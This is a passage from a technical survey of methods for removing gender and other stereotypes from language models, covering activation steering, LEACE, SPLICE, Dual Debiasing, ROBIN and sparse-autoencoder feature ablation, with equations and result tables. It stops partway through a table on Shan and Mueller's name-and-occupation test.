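Adding a fixed vector to every input's activations also changes those for inputs that contain no bias. *FairSteer* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) therefore trains a linear classifier to recognise activations that precede a stereotyped answer. The method intervenes only when the classifier gives a probability below 0.5 that the answer is unbiased. It then adds a vector, the average difference from biased to unbiased activations, at one middle layer. The vector came from 110 BBQ questions, each paired with a stereotyped answer and a neutral one.

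They also tested the same vector without the classifier, so that it was always on. This table gives accuracy on BBQ. It omits two Vicuna models because their published results for the always-on vector are identical to the last digit, probably through a copying error.

| Model | Unedited | Vector always on | Vector with detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32.2 | 39.3 | 46.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 48.6 | 52.8 | 74.0 |
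| Llama 3 8B | 71.0 | 62.2 | 90.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.2 | 59.8 | 73.4 |

In Llama 3, the always-on vector cut the ambiguous bias score from 13.6 to 0.7, but accuracy dropped by almost nine points. That drop would be expected if the vector made the model say "cannot be determined" even when the text gave the answer. With the detector, the bias score was 1.5 and accuracy rose by 19 points.

The detector's test was easy, however, because it had probably seen most of the questions. Li, Fan and colleagues trained it on four-fifths of a mixture that included 58,492 BBQ examples, and the benchmark they report results on has the same number of questions. On CrowS-Pairs, which measures which of two sentences a model finds more probable, Llama 3's stereotype score fell only from 67.8 to 66.8. Either the detector rarely activated on these unfamiliar inputs or the vector had little effect when the model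 had no neutral answer to choose.

Steering had little effect on general knowledge. MMLU scores changed by at most 0.4 points, but the detector's training data included MMLU questions. Scores on two science benchmarks outside its training data changed by at most 0.2 points. These benchmarks rarely involve stereotypes, so they mainly show that the detector stays off when it should. They rarely test the harder case, in which the detector fires on both the nurse example and the sister example.

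### Projecting the direction out

In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) projected out a gender direction at a single layer in eight models. They asked each model which gender a sentence indicated and measured $s$, the probability of a female answer minus the probability of a male one. Their bias score is the root mean square of $s$, so a score of 0 means the model favours neither gender on any sentence.

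They compared the ordinary difference in means with a weighted version. The weighted version measures each activation from the average of neutral sentences and gives more weight to sentences with a large $s$:

$$v_{\text{female}} = \frac{\sum_x s_x\,(h_x - \bar h_{\text{neutral}})}{\sum_x s_x}$$

The female vector is computed from sums over sentences that the model considers female. The steering direction is the difference between this vector and its male counterpart, after scaling both to length 1. In Llama 3.1 8B, projecting out the ordinary direction lowered the score from 0.65 to 0.60, while projecting out the weighted direction lowered it to 0.32. In Mistral-Nemo 12B, the ordinary direction lowered the score from 0.65 to 0.08, and the weighted direction lowered it to 0.02. The ordinary direction tended to correct some inputs too much and others too little.

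However, a score near 0 could reflect lost recall as well as reduced bias. Cyberey and colleagues replaced explicitly gendered words with neutral ones in half of their dataset, but most sentences in the other half still had such words. The model's answers to those sentences are also scored as bias. If the score falls to 0.02, the model has largely stopped reporting gender even when the sentence states it. This would be a severe loss of related recall, but it would be scored as an improvement.

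Image classifiers test steering where errors in either direction count. Gupta, Sethi and Sethi (2025), in *No Training Wheels*, used three datasets with known shortcuts. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, so a classifier may rely on the background. In CelebA, most people with blond hair are women, and in UTKFace, age influences a classifier that predicts gender. For each class, they took activations from a special token that collects information for the final classification, then subtracted the under-represented group's mean from the over-represented group's. For blond hair, for example, they subtracted the mean for men from the mean for women.

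They then removed the bias in two ways. The first projects out the single direction that works best on validation images at every layer and token. The second projects out a separate direction for each layer and token. Each table cell shows accuracy on the worst group, such as blond men, followed by average accuracy. For Waterbirds and UTKFace, the directions come from the landbird and male classes. The last column shows earlier results for GDRO, which retrains the model to do well on its worst group.

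| Dataset | Unedited | One direction everywhere | Separate directions | GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.5 / 89.4 | 76.5 / 94.1 | 84.0 / 92.5 | 91.4 / 93.5 |
| CelebA | 47.8 / 94.9 | 64.8 / 94.2 | 62.2 / 93.5 | 88.9 / 92.9 |
| UTKFace | 74.3 / 84.5 | 79.7 / 88.2 | 51.0 / 74.4 | 81.6 / 85.9 |

Projecting out one direction raised accuracy for the worst group on all three datasets and lowered average accuracy by at most 0.8 points. Retraining was still much better for blond men. Using separate directions worked best on Waterbirds but reduced accuracy for the worst group in UTKFace to about chance.

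Of the three datasets, UTKFace is the closest to the nurse and sister example, because age and gender both alter the appearance of a face, whereas a bird's background and its species are quite different properties. Projecting out a different direction at each layer can also remove something new each time, and some of what it removed here may have been gender itself. This explanation is untested because Gupta, Sethi and Sethi did not check what the activations still encoded.

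The fourth dataset, MultiNLI, tests whether a language model treats words like "never" as a sign of contradiction. Its published results appear faulty. The unedited model's scores are identical to those for CelebA, and with separate directions the worst group's accuracy (77.7%) is higher than the average (73.0%). These results therefore can't show whether the method works on text.

### Damage through heads that the edit never targets

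So far, the loss of recall has come from overlap between directions. Steering can also damage recall by changing where later heads attend. If an edit subtracts $c\,d$ from the residual stream at token $j$, the score that determines how much a head at token $i$ attends to it changes by

$$\Delta\,\text{score}_{ij} = -c\; q_i \cdot (d\,W_K)$$

where $q_i$ is the head's query, $W_K$ is the matrix that produces its keys, and the formula ignores rescaling. When the head attends less to a token, it copies less of everything stored there, including information at right angles to $d$.

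Suppose a head gives "sister" 60% of its attention, and an edit lowers its score for that word by 1.5. The softmax then reduces the word's share to about 25%, so the head passes on less than half as much of the information that a sister is female, even if the edit doesn't change that information itself.

Ferrando and colleagues added their direction for unfamiliar names to Gemma 2 2B at the last token of names the model knew. Later attention heads that extract facts, including one in layer 18 and another in layer 20, then attended less to the name. A direction for recognised names had the opposite effect. They used a random vector of the same length for comparison. The direction for unfamiliar names had less effect in the 9B model.

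These pushes were about twice the typical length of the residual stream vector, much stronger than most bias corrections should need. They still show that a small overlap between the bias and recall directions does not guarantee that steering will leave recall intact. After steering against a gender stereotype, an experimenter should also check whether later heads still attend to "sister".

### Choosing a layer and strength within a budget

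More strength usually removes more of a bias and does more damage, so one can decide in advance how much damage is acceptable. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, applied this approach to *contrastive activation addition*, which adds a multiple $\alpha$ of a difference in means. The experiments covered seven behaviours in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes, which is a learned bias in its own right. The procedure was as follows:

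1. Compute a direction at every layer from pairs of answers, one showing the behaviour and one not.
2. Find the layer where steering changes the behaviour most, counting both increases and decreases. Ignore other abilities at this stage.
3. At that layer, test several strengths on MMLU and two other benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. Reject a strength if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for any benchmark shows a loss beyond the budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points.
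4. Choose the remaining strength that changes the behaviour most, which may be 0.
5. Fix the layer and strength, then test both the behaviour and the benchmarks on new questions.

There were 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction of change. An edit passed the final test if it still changed the behaviour and stayed within the budget.

| Allowed loss | Combinations with a usable strength | Passed on new questions |
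|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 of 56 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 of 56 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 of 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

The edits reliably changed the behaviour. Across the 109 distinct edits, the probability of the intended answer rose by an average of 12.5 percentage points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 on new ones. Random directions of the same length produced almost no change. With the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 edits still changed the behaviour, so most failures were on the benchmarks.

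Part of that failure rate is statistical noise. If an edit changed 10% of the answers on a 1,500-question benchmark, half for the better and half for the worse, the true loss would be zero, but the lower end of the confidence interval would still be around −1.6 points, so the edit would fail a 1-point limit. A limit that strict requires larger benchmarks.

The budget limits losses only on the benchmarks it covers. With the 3-point budget, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average, and accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell by about 10 points. The mathematics test had only 64 questions, and the fall was statistically clear in 14 of the 56 combinations. For gender, the obvious remedy is to add sister sentences to the protected benchmarks. Raj did not include any recall closely related to the target behaviour, where the damage should be greatest.

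The change in behaviour also weakened on questions about other subjects and in free text. When Raj built sycophancy directions from questions on one subject and tested them on another, edits that had worked on their own subject typically kept about 46% of their effect. In free text, steering against sycophancy lowered its average rating from 2.29 to 1.35, as scored by a language model on a scale from 0 to 4, but steering against hallucination raised its average rating from 1.86 to about 2.08.

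*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) used a similar rule for cases where a misleading cue in the prompt changes a model's answer. It chose the strength that corrected the most errors while preserving at least 90% of the answers that had stayed correct despite the cue. At that strength, subtracting the bias direction corrected 7–20% of the errors, depending on the model. Most of the bias therefore remained, even though the rule allowed a fairly large loss of correct answers.

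### Variation across models and inputs

Settings that work in one model may not suit another. In Raj's experiments, the best layers were 12 to 16 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B but 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B. The effect can differ too. In Llama 3.2 3B, Li, Song and colleagues found that the ambiguous BBQ score did not change in any of six categories, while the disambiguated score fell in all six. Unlike in the Qwen models, steering changed whom the model named but hardly affected how often it answered. The edit worked best in this model, but the ambiguous score alone would have made it look like a failure.

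*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many models showed no improvement, and some became worse, even after extensive tuning. None of these methods uses a bias direction, so the study provides only indirect evidence about debiasing. It is still relevant because these methods, too, had looked promising in the few models their inventors tested.

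## Removing several directions while protecting the related knowledge

A single direction often captures only part of a bias. Gonen and Goldberg found that word vectors still clustered by gender after the "she"-to-"he" direction was removed. In *Dual Debiasing*, Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025) found that stereotyped gender covaried weakly with more than 700 dimensions in one MLP layer of Llama 2 13B, while factual gender was concentrated in a few.

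Projecting out a single direction can also remove recall that overlaps with it. Researchers have therefore developed edits that remove several directions at once and limit the damage, either by keeping the overall change small or by protecting a specific kind of knowledge.

### Repeated projection

*Iterative null-space projection*, a method from 2020, trains a linear classifier to predict the unwanted property and projects out the direction that the classifier uses. It then trains a new classifier on what remains, repeating this until no classifier does better than chance. The null space in the name is the set of changes to the activation that leave the classifier's output the same. The procedure has no step to protect related recall.

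In the two-direction example, two rounds destroy recall completely. Suppose $b$ and $r$ vary independently across the training sentences. The best first classifier depends only on $b$, so its direction is perpendicular to $v$. Projecting it out leaves $(r + b\cos\theta)\,v$, which still depends on $b$. A second classifier can therefore use the direction $v$ to predict the stereotype. Projecting out $v$ then leaves nothing.

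Real activations have more dimensions, but repeated null-space projection uses them up quickly. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) compares two ways of removing part-of-speech information from BERT's 768-dimensional activations. Twenty rounds of null-space projection removed 360 dimensions, while the paper's own method removed 17. Even after those twenty rounds, a classifier could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech.

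### LEACE

That method, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), rests on a proof about linear classifiers. No linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, every group has the same average activation. This is equivalent to zero covariance between the activation $x$ and the group label $z$. One can therefore compute the edit directly from the covariance, without training any classifiers:

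$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[x])$$

The matrix $W$ "whitens" the activations, rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction. $P$ projects onto the directions that covary with the label after whitening, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. Among the edits that equalise the group averages, LEACE changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance.

In the two-direction example, if $b$ and $r$ are uncorrelated and $b$ averages zero, LEACE subtracts exactly $b\,u$ and leaves $r\,v$. Unlike ordinary projection, it uses the covariances to determine how much of the reading along $u$ comes from $b$ and how much from $r$.

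Belrose and colleagues also applied the method to every layer of several language models. They fitted the edits one layer at a time, in order, because editing one layer changes the activations in the next. In LLaMA 7B, erasing part-of-speech information raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same kind of information with an ordinary projection raised it to 3.24, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. Most of the difference between 1.73 and 3.24 is probably due to damage to other information, although the ordinary projection also lacked the constant that keeps the average activation unchanged.

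The guarantee is exact only on the data used to fit the edit, and a nonlinear classifier may still detect the property.

### When the bias and the fact are correlated

LEACE has a more serious problem if bias and recall are correlated in the fitting data. Suppose $r$ tends to rise by 0.5 for every unit of $b$, because texts about nurses often say that the nurse is a woman. If both average zero, LEACE leaves $(r - 0.5b)\,v$. The plain sister sentence keeps its recall strength of 3, but the sentence about a sister who is a nurse loses some recall, dropping from 3 to 2. The nurse sentence goes from 0 to −1, which reverses the stereotype by pushing the model towards "he".

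He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that some such conflict is unavoidable. To see why, suppose a text states that 80% of the people in stereotypically female jobs are women, compared with 20% in stereotypically male jobs. Let $m_f$ and $m_m$ be the average activations for people described as women and as men, and suppose the job itself has no further effect. The averages for the two groups of jobs still differ by

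$$(0.8 - 0.2)\,(m_f - m_m)$$

LEACE must reduce this difference to zero. It can erase the stated gender, so that $m_f = m_m$, or it can introduce an opposite difference between jobs among people of the same gender. In the second case, one can still infer the type of job from the activations once the person's gender is known.

This probably explains an odd result from Belrose and colleagues. They used LEACE to remove gender from BERT's vectors for short biographies, then tested a classifier that predicted each person's profession. The typical gap between how often it recognised a profession for women and for men fell from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But retraining the classifier on the edited vectors brought the gap back up to 0.158. LEACE equalises women and men overall, but not necessarily within each profession.

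TC-LEACE, a variant of LEACE proposed by He and colleagues, equalises the averages within each group of the protected property. For gender, it would give nurses and pilots the same average among women, and separately among men, while keeping the overall difference between women and men. He and colleagues tested it on chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the protected property and the presence of a chest tube as the unwanted one. TC-LEACE recovered most of the diagnostic performance that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, and kept leakage within a preset margin of LEACE's. They tested only image models, so its effect on a language model's pronouns is unknown.

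### Oblique projection

LEACE keeps the total change small, but a small change can still fall on the knowledge one wants to keep. An *oblique projection* can protect a chosen direction exactly. To remove $u$ and leave $v$ intact, take a direction $w$ perpendicular to $v$ and apply

$$x \mapsto x - \frac{x \cdot w}{u \cdot w}\,u$$

Because $w$ is perpendicular to the recall direction $v$, the fraction equals $b$, and the edit subtracts $b\,u$. However, if $w$ has length 1 and lies in the plane of $u$ and $v$, then $u \cdot w = \sin\theta$, so the edit multiplies any error in the reading along $w$ by $1/\sin\theta$.

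| Angle between $u$ and $v$ | Recall kept by ordinary projection | Recall kept by oblique projection | Growth of errors in the oblique projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60° | 0.75 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 30° | 0.25 | 1 | 2 |
| 10° | 0.03 | 1 | 5.8 |

At 60°, the edit has small side effects. At 10°, it preserves recall on average but adds large errors on individual inputs, and at 0° the edit is impossible.

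Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, turned this idea into a method called SPLICE. It removes all covariance with the unwanted label $z$ and preserves the covariance with a protected label $y$:

$$P\,\Sigma_{xz} = 0, \qquad P\,\Sigma_{xy} = \Sigma_{xy}$$

Among the projections that meet both conditions, SPLICE uses the one that changes the activations least:

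$$P = W^{+}\,V\,(U^\top V)^{-1}\,U^\top W$$

After whitening, the columns of $U$ span the space perpendicular to the unwanted directions, and the columns of $V$ span the space the edit keeps, which includes the protected directions. As the unwanted and protected directions get closer to each other, $U^\top V$ becomes nearly singular, so inverting it amplifies small errors, as in the table.

Protecting the covariance matters mainly when the rest of the model stays fixed. Holstege and colleagues prove that all projections that remove the same directions lead to the same predictions if a linear output layer is then retrained without regularisation. Developers rarely retrain the output layer of a large language model, so the choice of projection matters for these models.

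They tested it on the last layer of three Llama models, using professions with two scores each. One score measures how strongly a stereotype links the word to men, and the other measures the factual link, which separates "waiter" from "waitress". The table shows the factor by which a one-unit rise in each score multiplies the odds of "he" over "she", so 1 means no effect. Each cell lists the factor for the stereotype score first and the factual score second.

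| Model | Unedited | Ordinary projection | LEACE | SPLICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.59, 15.71 | 0.80, 5.90 | 0.85, 12.14 | 0.79, 24.27 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.84, 20.2 | 0.84, 4.81 | 0.88, 16.32 | 0.81, 33.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.98, 19.02 | 0.87, 3.50 | 0.88, 7.68 | 0.82, 13.43 |

All three edits removed the stereotype and slightly reversed it, but they differed greatly in how much factual gender they kept. Ordinary projection did worst in every model. SPLICE did best, but it still changed the effect of factual gender, which rose by more than half in the Llama 2 models and fell by almost a third in Llama 3.

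The rise may come from preserving covariance when the two scores are correlated. In the two-direction example, SPLICE multiplies the recall strength of the plain sister sentence by $1/(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $b$ and $r$. The remaining recall must be stronger to make up for what the edit removes.

The edit worked at the last layer, which is encouraging because both kinds of gender push towards the same pronoun there. The activations at that layer must still contain enough other information to distinguish a stereotype from a fact. In middle layers, however, SPLICE sometimes fails. It preserves the protected covariance even when that requires a large change, so it can distort the activations badly.

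### Keeping factual gender

In *Don't Forget About Pronouns*, Limisiewicz and Mareček (2022) made an earlier attempt to protect factual gender, using the first generation of transformers. They worked with sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she was caring". To measure the stereotype, they showed the model "nurse" and hid the pronoun. To measure factual gender, they showed the pronoun and hid "nurse". In both cases they compared the activations with those for the sentence with both words hidden.

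They then trained a probe that rotates the activations into new coordinates and gives each coordinate two weights, one for stereotypical gender and one for factual gender. Most weights ended up close to zero. A basic filter fixes every coordinate whose stereotype weight is above a tiny threshold. A protective filter spares those whose factual weight is larger.

This table shows the effect of filtering the last layer. The first two columns of numbers measure how strongly nouns shift the model's preference between "he" and "she", as an average of squared values. The shift should be small for neutral nouns such as "nurse" and large for gendered ones such as "queen". The last column gives accuracy at filling in hidden pronouns in ordinary paragraphs.

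| Model and filter | Neutral nouns | Gendered nouns | Pronoun accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base, unedited | 0.504 | 6.177 | 73.2% |
| BERT base, basic | 0.136 | 2.914 | 63.2% |
| BERT base, protective | 0.184 | 3.780 | 65.9% |
| BERT large, unedited | 0.099 | 1.363 | 79.9% |
| BERT large, basic | 0.051 | 0.701 | 69.0% |
| BERT large, protective | 0.057 | 1.156 | 75.4% |
| ELECTRA, unedited | 0.367 | 1.360 | 65.2% |
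| ELECTRA, basic | 0.124 | 0.100 | 50.6% |
| ELECTRA, protective | 0.186 | 0.901 | 70.0% |

In ELECTRA, the basic filter almost erased the difference between "king" and "queen". Accuracy on female pronouns fell from 62.4% to 28.0%, while accuracy on male pronouns rose. The protective filter avoided this collapse but reduced bias less. In BERT base it helped much less, and pronoun accuracy stayed well below that of the unedited model. The filter keeps or removes each coordinate as a whole, so it can't separate gender bias from factual gender information when one coordinate carries both.

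The 2025 successor, Dual Debiasing, builds the protection into LEACE and applies it to the weights of MLP layers in Llama models. Its starting point is a theorem about when LEACE leaves factual gender alone. The two kinds of gender must covary with the activation along perpendicular directions, and they must be independent of each other once the activation is known. Limisiewicz and colleagues consider these conditions unlikely to hold in practice, so they relax the method:

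1. Collect activations for 219 stereotyped professions and for 13 factual pairs such as "king" and "queen".
2. Whiten the activations and find the dimensions that covary with either kind of gender.
3. Keep a dimension if its covariance with the stereotype is below a threshold, set to 0.05 in the main experiments. (The formal description words this rule differently, but the plot of the dimensions uses this version.)
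4. Remove the other dimensions and store the result in the layer's weights.

They tested the edit on professions they had not used to fit it. The table shows how much the probability of "he" minus that of "she" changes with the stereotype score (first) and the factual gender score (second).

| Model | Unedited | LEACE without protection | Dual Debiasing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.234, 0.311 | 0.118, 0.171 | 0.128, 0.187 |
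| Llama 2 13B | 0.244, 0.322 | 0.098, 0.159 | 0.119, 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.262, 0.333 | 0.084, 0.157 | 0.140, 0.209 |

Dual Debiasing roughly halved the effect of stereotypes but also removed 36–40% of the effect of factual gender. Its advantage over LEACE is clear only in Llama 2 13B, where protection restored more of the effect of factual gender (0.047) than of stereotypes (0.021). In Llama 3, protection weakened the edit without making it more selective, restoring slightly more of the effect of stereotypes (0.056) than of factual gender (0.052).

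In Llama 2 13B, the method only partly protected factual gender. In the 12 edited layers, it removed about 99% of the covariance with stereotypes, but also 54–69% of the covariance with factual gender. Half of the stereotype's effect on pronouns remained, probably because the edit left the attention heads and the other MLP layers unchanged.

General performance changed little in this model. Perplexity rose from 19.68 to 19.90, and accuracy on two sets of science questions fell by 1.4 and 0.7 points. In the smaller Llama 2 model, perplexity rose from 21.28 to 23.66. Limisiewicz and colleagues report in the published version that its accuracy on MMLU fell from 35.5% to 34.0%.

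Protection had a clearer benefit in translation, where German and Czech require a gender for most professions. In a model translating into German, LEACE without protection reduced the accuracy gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped cases from 30.5 to 20.5 points but widened the gap between masculine and feminine cases from 3.7 to 10.0. Dual Debiasing reduced the two gaps to 22.6 and 3.3. For Czech, Dual Debiasing still widened the gap between masculine and feminine cases from 2.1 to 14.6. A higher threshold, which spares more dimensions, limited that gap to 7.2.

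### ROBIN

Jahan's method, ROBIN (Repair Of Bias via INtervention), published in July 2026, limits the damage in another way. It removes several directions, but only inside selected attention heads. It uses WinoBias, a benchmark of sentences that mention two occupations and a pronoun. Swapping the pronoun in each sentence gave 1,584 pairs. The method then works as follows:

1. For each sentence, compute the loss on the pronoun and its gradient with respect to the attention weights of every head $h$. Call the size of this gradient $g_h$.
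2. Average $g_h$ over all sentences to get $G_h$, and average $g_h^2$ to get $C_h$. The second average gives more weight to heads that respond strongly to a few sentences.
3. Put both on a common scale and add them, $F_h = z(G_h) + z(C_h)$, where $z$ subtracts the mean over heads and divides by the standard deviation. Select the 20 heads with the highest scores.
4. In each selected head, take up to 400 pairs and subtract the head's output at the pronoun in one version from its output in the other. Stack the differences as rows of a matrix, and let the rows of $V_h$ be its top four right singular vectors, the four perpendicular directions that account for most of the differences.
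5. When the model runs, replace the head's output $x_h$ with $x_h - V_h^\top V_h\,x_h$.

The last step is an ordinary projection with four directions instead of one. It needs no retraining and makes the model 7–11% slower.

Jahan compared ROBIN with zeroing 20 heads chosen by either $G_h$ or $C_h$ alone. Each cell shows the WinoBias gap (the average difference, in percentage points, between the probabilities of the two pronouns), followed by perplexity on Wikipedia text, or pseudo-perplexity for the BERT models. Lower is better for both.

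| Model | Unedited | Zeroing, by $G_h$ | Zeroing, by $C_h$ | ROBIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 10.78, 13.56 | 2.15, 25.16 | 2.15, 25.16 | 2.51, 14.48 |
| BERT | 45.97, 12.11 | 20.73, 13.43 | 27.08, 15.93 | 19.14, 11.98 |
| DistilGPT-2 | 14.65, 126.23 | 4.49, 311.88 | 4.18, 250.00 | 6.95, 135.29 |
| GPT-2 | 15.34, 71.35 | 10.50, 96.31 | 10.50, 96.31 | 9.78, 75.59 |

In BERT and GPT-2, ROBIN reduced the gap more than zeroing did and harmed general prediction less. In DistilGPT-2, zeroing reduced the gap more, but perplexity roughly doubled or worse. Some of that extra reduction may come from damage to the model rather than debiasing, because the gap compares raw probabilities and so shrinks when a damaged model assigns less probability to both pronouns.

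The different rankings shared at least 15 of their top 20 heads, so the advantage over zeroing probably comes from how ROBIN edits the heads. Each head's output in these models has 64 dimensions, and ROBIN removes four directions from it, leaving the other 60 unchanged. Removing four random directions from the same heads would have been a useful control, because it would have shown how much of the fall in the gap depends on the chosen directions.

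The size of the bias reduction is less certain, because Jahan used WinoBias to rank the heads, estimate the directions and test the result. The edit may therefore work best on sentences like those in WinoBias. On StereoSet, a separate check, the preference for stereotypes rose slightly in BERT (from 54.75% to 55.75%), DistilGPT-2 (61.87% to 62.63%) and GPT-2 (60.16% to 61.68%).

ROBIN's effect on related recall is unknown. Perplexity on Wikipedia text is a poor measure of whether a model still writes "she" after "sister", and Veloso and Schütze showed that an edit can look successful on stereotyped prompts while damaging factual gender. There is reason to expect such damage from ROBIN, because it estimates its directions from the difference between "he" and "she", which is a difference in factual gender. The selected heads may lose information about which pronoun a text has already used,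 which a model needs to refer to the same person consistently.

The gap has a similar flaw, since it counts any difference between the two pronouns as bias. That is reasonable for a sentence about a mechanic and a clerk, but a model with no gap on sentences about sisters would have lost the information that sisters are female. Jahan acknowledges that the measure does not suit cases where gender is relevant to the meaning.

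One could instead estimate the unwanted directions from pairs such as "nurse" and "pilot" and the protected ones from "sister" and "brother", then apply an oblique projection inside each head. Whether this would work depends on the angle between the two sets of directions, which Jahan did not measure.

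## Ablating sparse-autoencoder features

Steering and projection need directions that an experimenter estimates from labelled examples, such as pairs of nurse and pilot sentences. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its directions from ordinary text without labels. If it represents stereotyped and factual gender with different features, a developer can switch off the stereotyped-gender feature and keep the factual one.

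### From activation to features and back

Researchers train an SAE on a large sample of activations from one place in a language model, such as the residual stream after a particular layer. The language model itself does not change. For each activation $x$, training repeats four steps:

1. The *encoder* computes a strength for every feature, $f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$. The function $\sigma$ turns negative values into zeros.
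2. The result is a *sparse code*, a long list of strengths that are mostly zero. In the SAEs that Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained for the small model Pythia-70M, the list is 64 times as long as the activation.
3. The *decoder* rebuilds the activation as $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\,d_i$, where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to lower the loss

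$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises the total strength, which pushes most strengths to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Newer designs enforce sparsity in other ways. A TopK SAE keeps only the $k$ highest strengths, and a JumpReLU SAE sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero.

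The penalty makes strengths slightly too low. If an activation is $2u$ and the SAE has a feature with direction $u$ and strength $f$, the loss is $(2-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is lowest at $f = 2 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the strength is 1.8, so ablating the feature would leave $0.2u$ of the bias behind.

To ablate a feature, the experimenter sets its strength to zero at each token while the model runs. This subtracts $f_i\,d_i$, where $f_i$ varies by token. If a stereotype feature has a strength of 2 at "nurse" and 0 at "is" and "nice", the edit applies only at "nurse". Strengths can't be negative, so female and male stereotypes need separate features. Removing the stereotype from a sentence about a pilot requires ablating the male feature, because ablating the female one leaves that sentence unchanged.

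Ablating a feature changes the model's activations only where the encoder marks that feature as active, so the edit is only as precise as the encoder. If the feature activates on a harmless sentence, ablating it removes something other than the bias.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured how well SAE features detect a word's first letter, a task with clear answers. For each letter, they picked the feature in Gemma 2 2B's SAEs that best matched a linear probe. None of the SAEs did as well as the probes. SAEs with few active features per token tended to miss words, while those with many gave more false alarms. Features for a stereotype may well be less reliable, since a stereotype is much vaguer than a first letter.

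### Choosing which features to remove

A dictionary can hold tens of thousands of features, and researchers have used three main criteria to choose among them. One is human judgement, in which a person reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly, looks at the words it promotes, and decides whether it represents the bias. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, used a language model to make this judgement. Its agreement with human ratings, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for professions. It tended to miss features related to the concept.

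Another criterion is correlation with an attribute of the input, such as whether a name is female. The third is attribution to the output, which estimates how much a feature contributes to the answer $y$:

$$\text{effect of } i = \log p(y) - \log p\big(y \mid \text{do}(f_i = 0)\big)$$

Integrated gradients can approximate this for all features at once. If the output comes from a linear classifier that reads the SAE's reconstruction directly, the score has a simple form. Karvonen and colleagues use

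$$(d_i \cdot p)\,(\bar{f}_i^{+} - \bar{f}_i^{-})$$

where $p$ holds the classifier's weights and the second factor is the difference in the feature's average strength between inputs with and without the concept. A feature scores zero if the classifier ignores its direction or if it is equally active on both groups.

Correlation and attribution often select different features, because detecting something in the input and changing the output are separate roles. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, scored features of Gemma 2 2B and 9B for each role. Both scores use the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most when multiplied by the unembedding matrix. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much turning the feature up on the neutral prompt "In my experience," raises the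 probability of the highest-ranked listed token.

Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. One feature in layer 8 detected the word "primary", but turning it up moderately had no effect, and turning it up further made the model repeat "school". Turning up a feature in layer 22 that promoted "hair" made the model write fluent sentences about a girl's hair.

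Discarding features with low output scores raised the average number of on-topic tokens in a short continuation from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Discarding random features had no significant effect. On the steering benchmark AxBench, filtering by output score improved SAE steering by a factor of 1.9 at one layer and 1.2 at another, compared with unfiltered features in the same rerun.

These experiments amplified features, so they are indirect evidence about which ones to remove. They also suggest a difficulty for debiasing, because the features that drive the output are mostly in late layers, where "nurse" and "sister" push the model towards "she" along the same direction. A late feature that strongly promotes "she" may reflect either the stereotype about nurses or the meaning of "sister", so the most effective features to edit could also be the least selective.

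*Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap for stereotypes in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters. A probe best distinguished stereotyped answers from correct ones near the middle of the network, but the estimated influence on the answer peaked at the last layer, 36–53% of the model's depth later.

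### A test that protects names

*Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (Shan and Mueller, 2025) compared the selection methods on a bias and a related recall ability together, using five tasks on Gemma 2 9B. Two tasks test the recall to protect by having the model label names by race or gender. In two others, the model assigns a race or gender to occupations, and any consistent preference counts as a stereotype. In the fifth, it assigns a level of education to occupations, and some associations are legitimate because some jobs require a degree.

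Each prompt listed eight words and asked for a label after each one. There were 400 names and 41 occupations, and each occupation appeared eight times per task. Shan and Mueller measured bias by how far the model's answers departed from a reference distribution:

$$\text{KL} = \sum_c P(c)\,\log\frac{P(c)}{R(c)}$$

$P(c)$ is the share of answers with label $c$. The reference $R$ is an even split for race and gender, and US labour statistics for education. A score of 0 means the answers match the reference exactly.

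They then ranked features by attribution or by correlation, took the top 100 in each layer, and set them to zero at the last token of each name or occupation. They also tried zeroing the features that appeared on both lists. The table gives name accuracy followed by occupation bias.

| Features found on | Selected by | Race | Gender |
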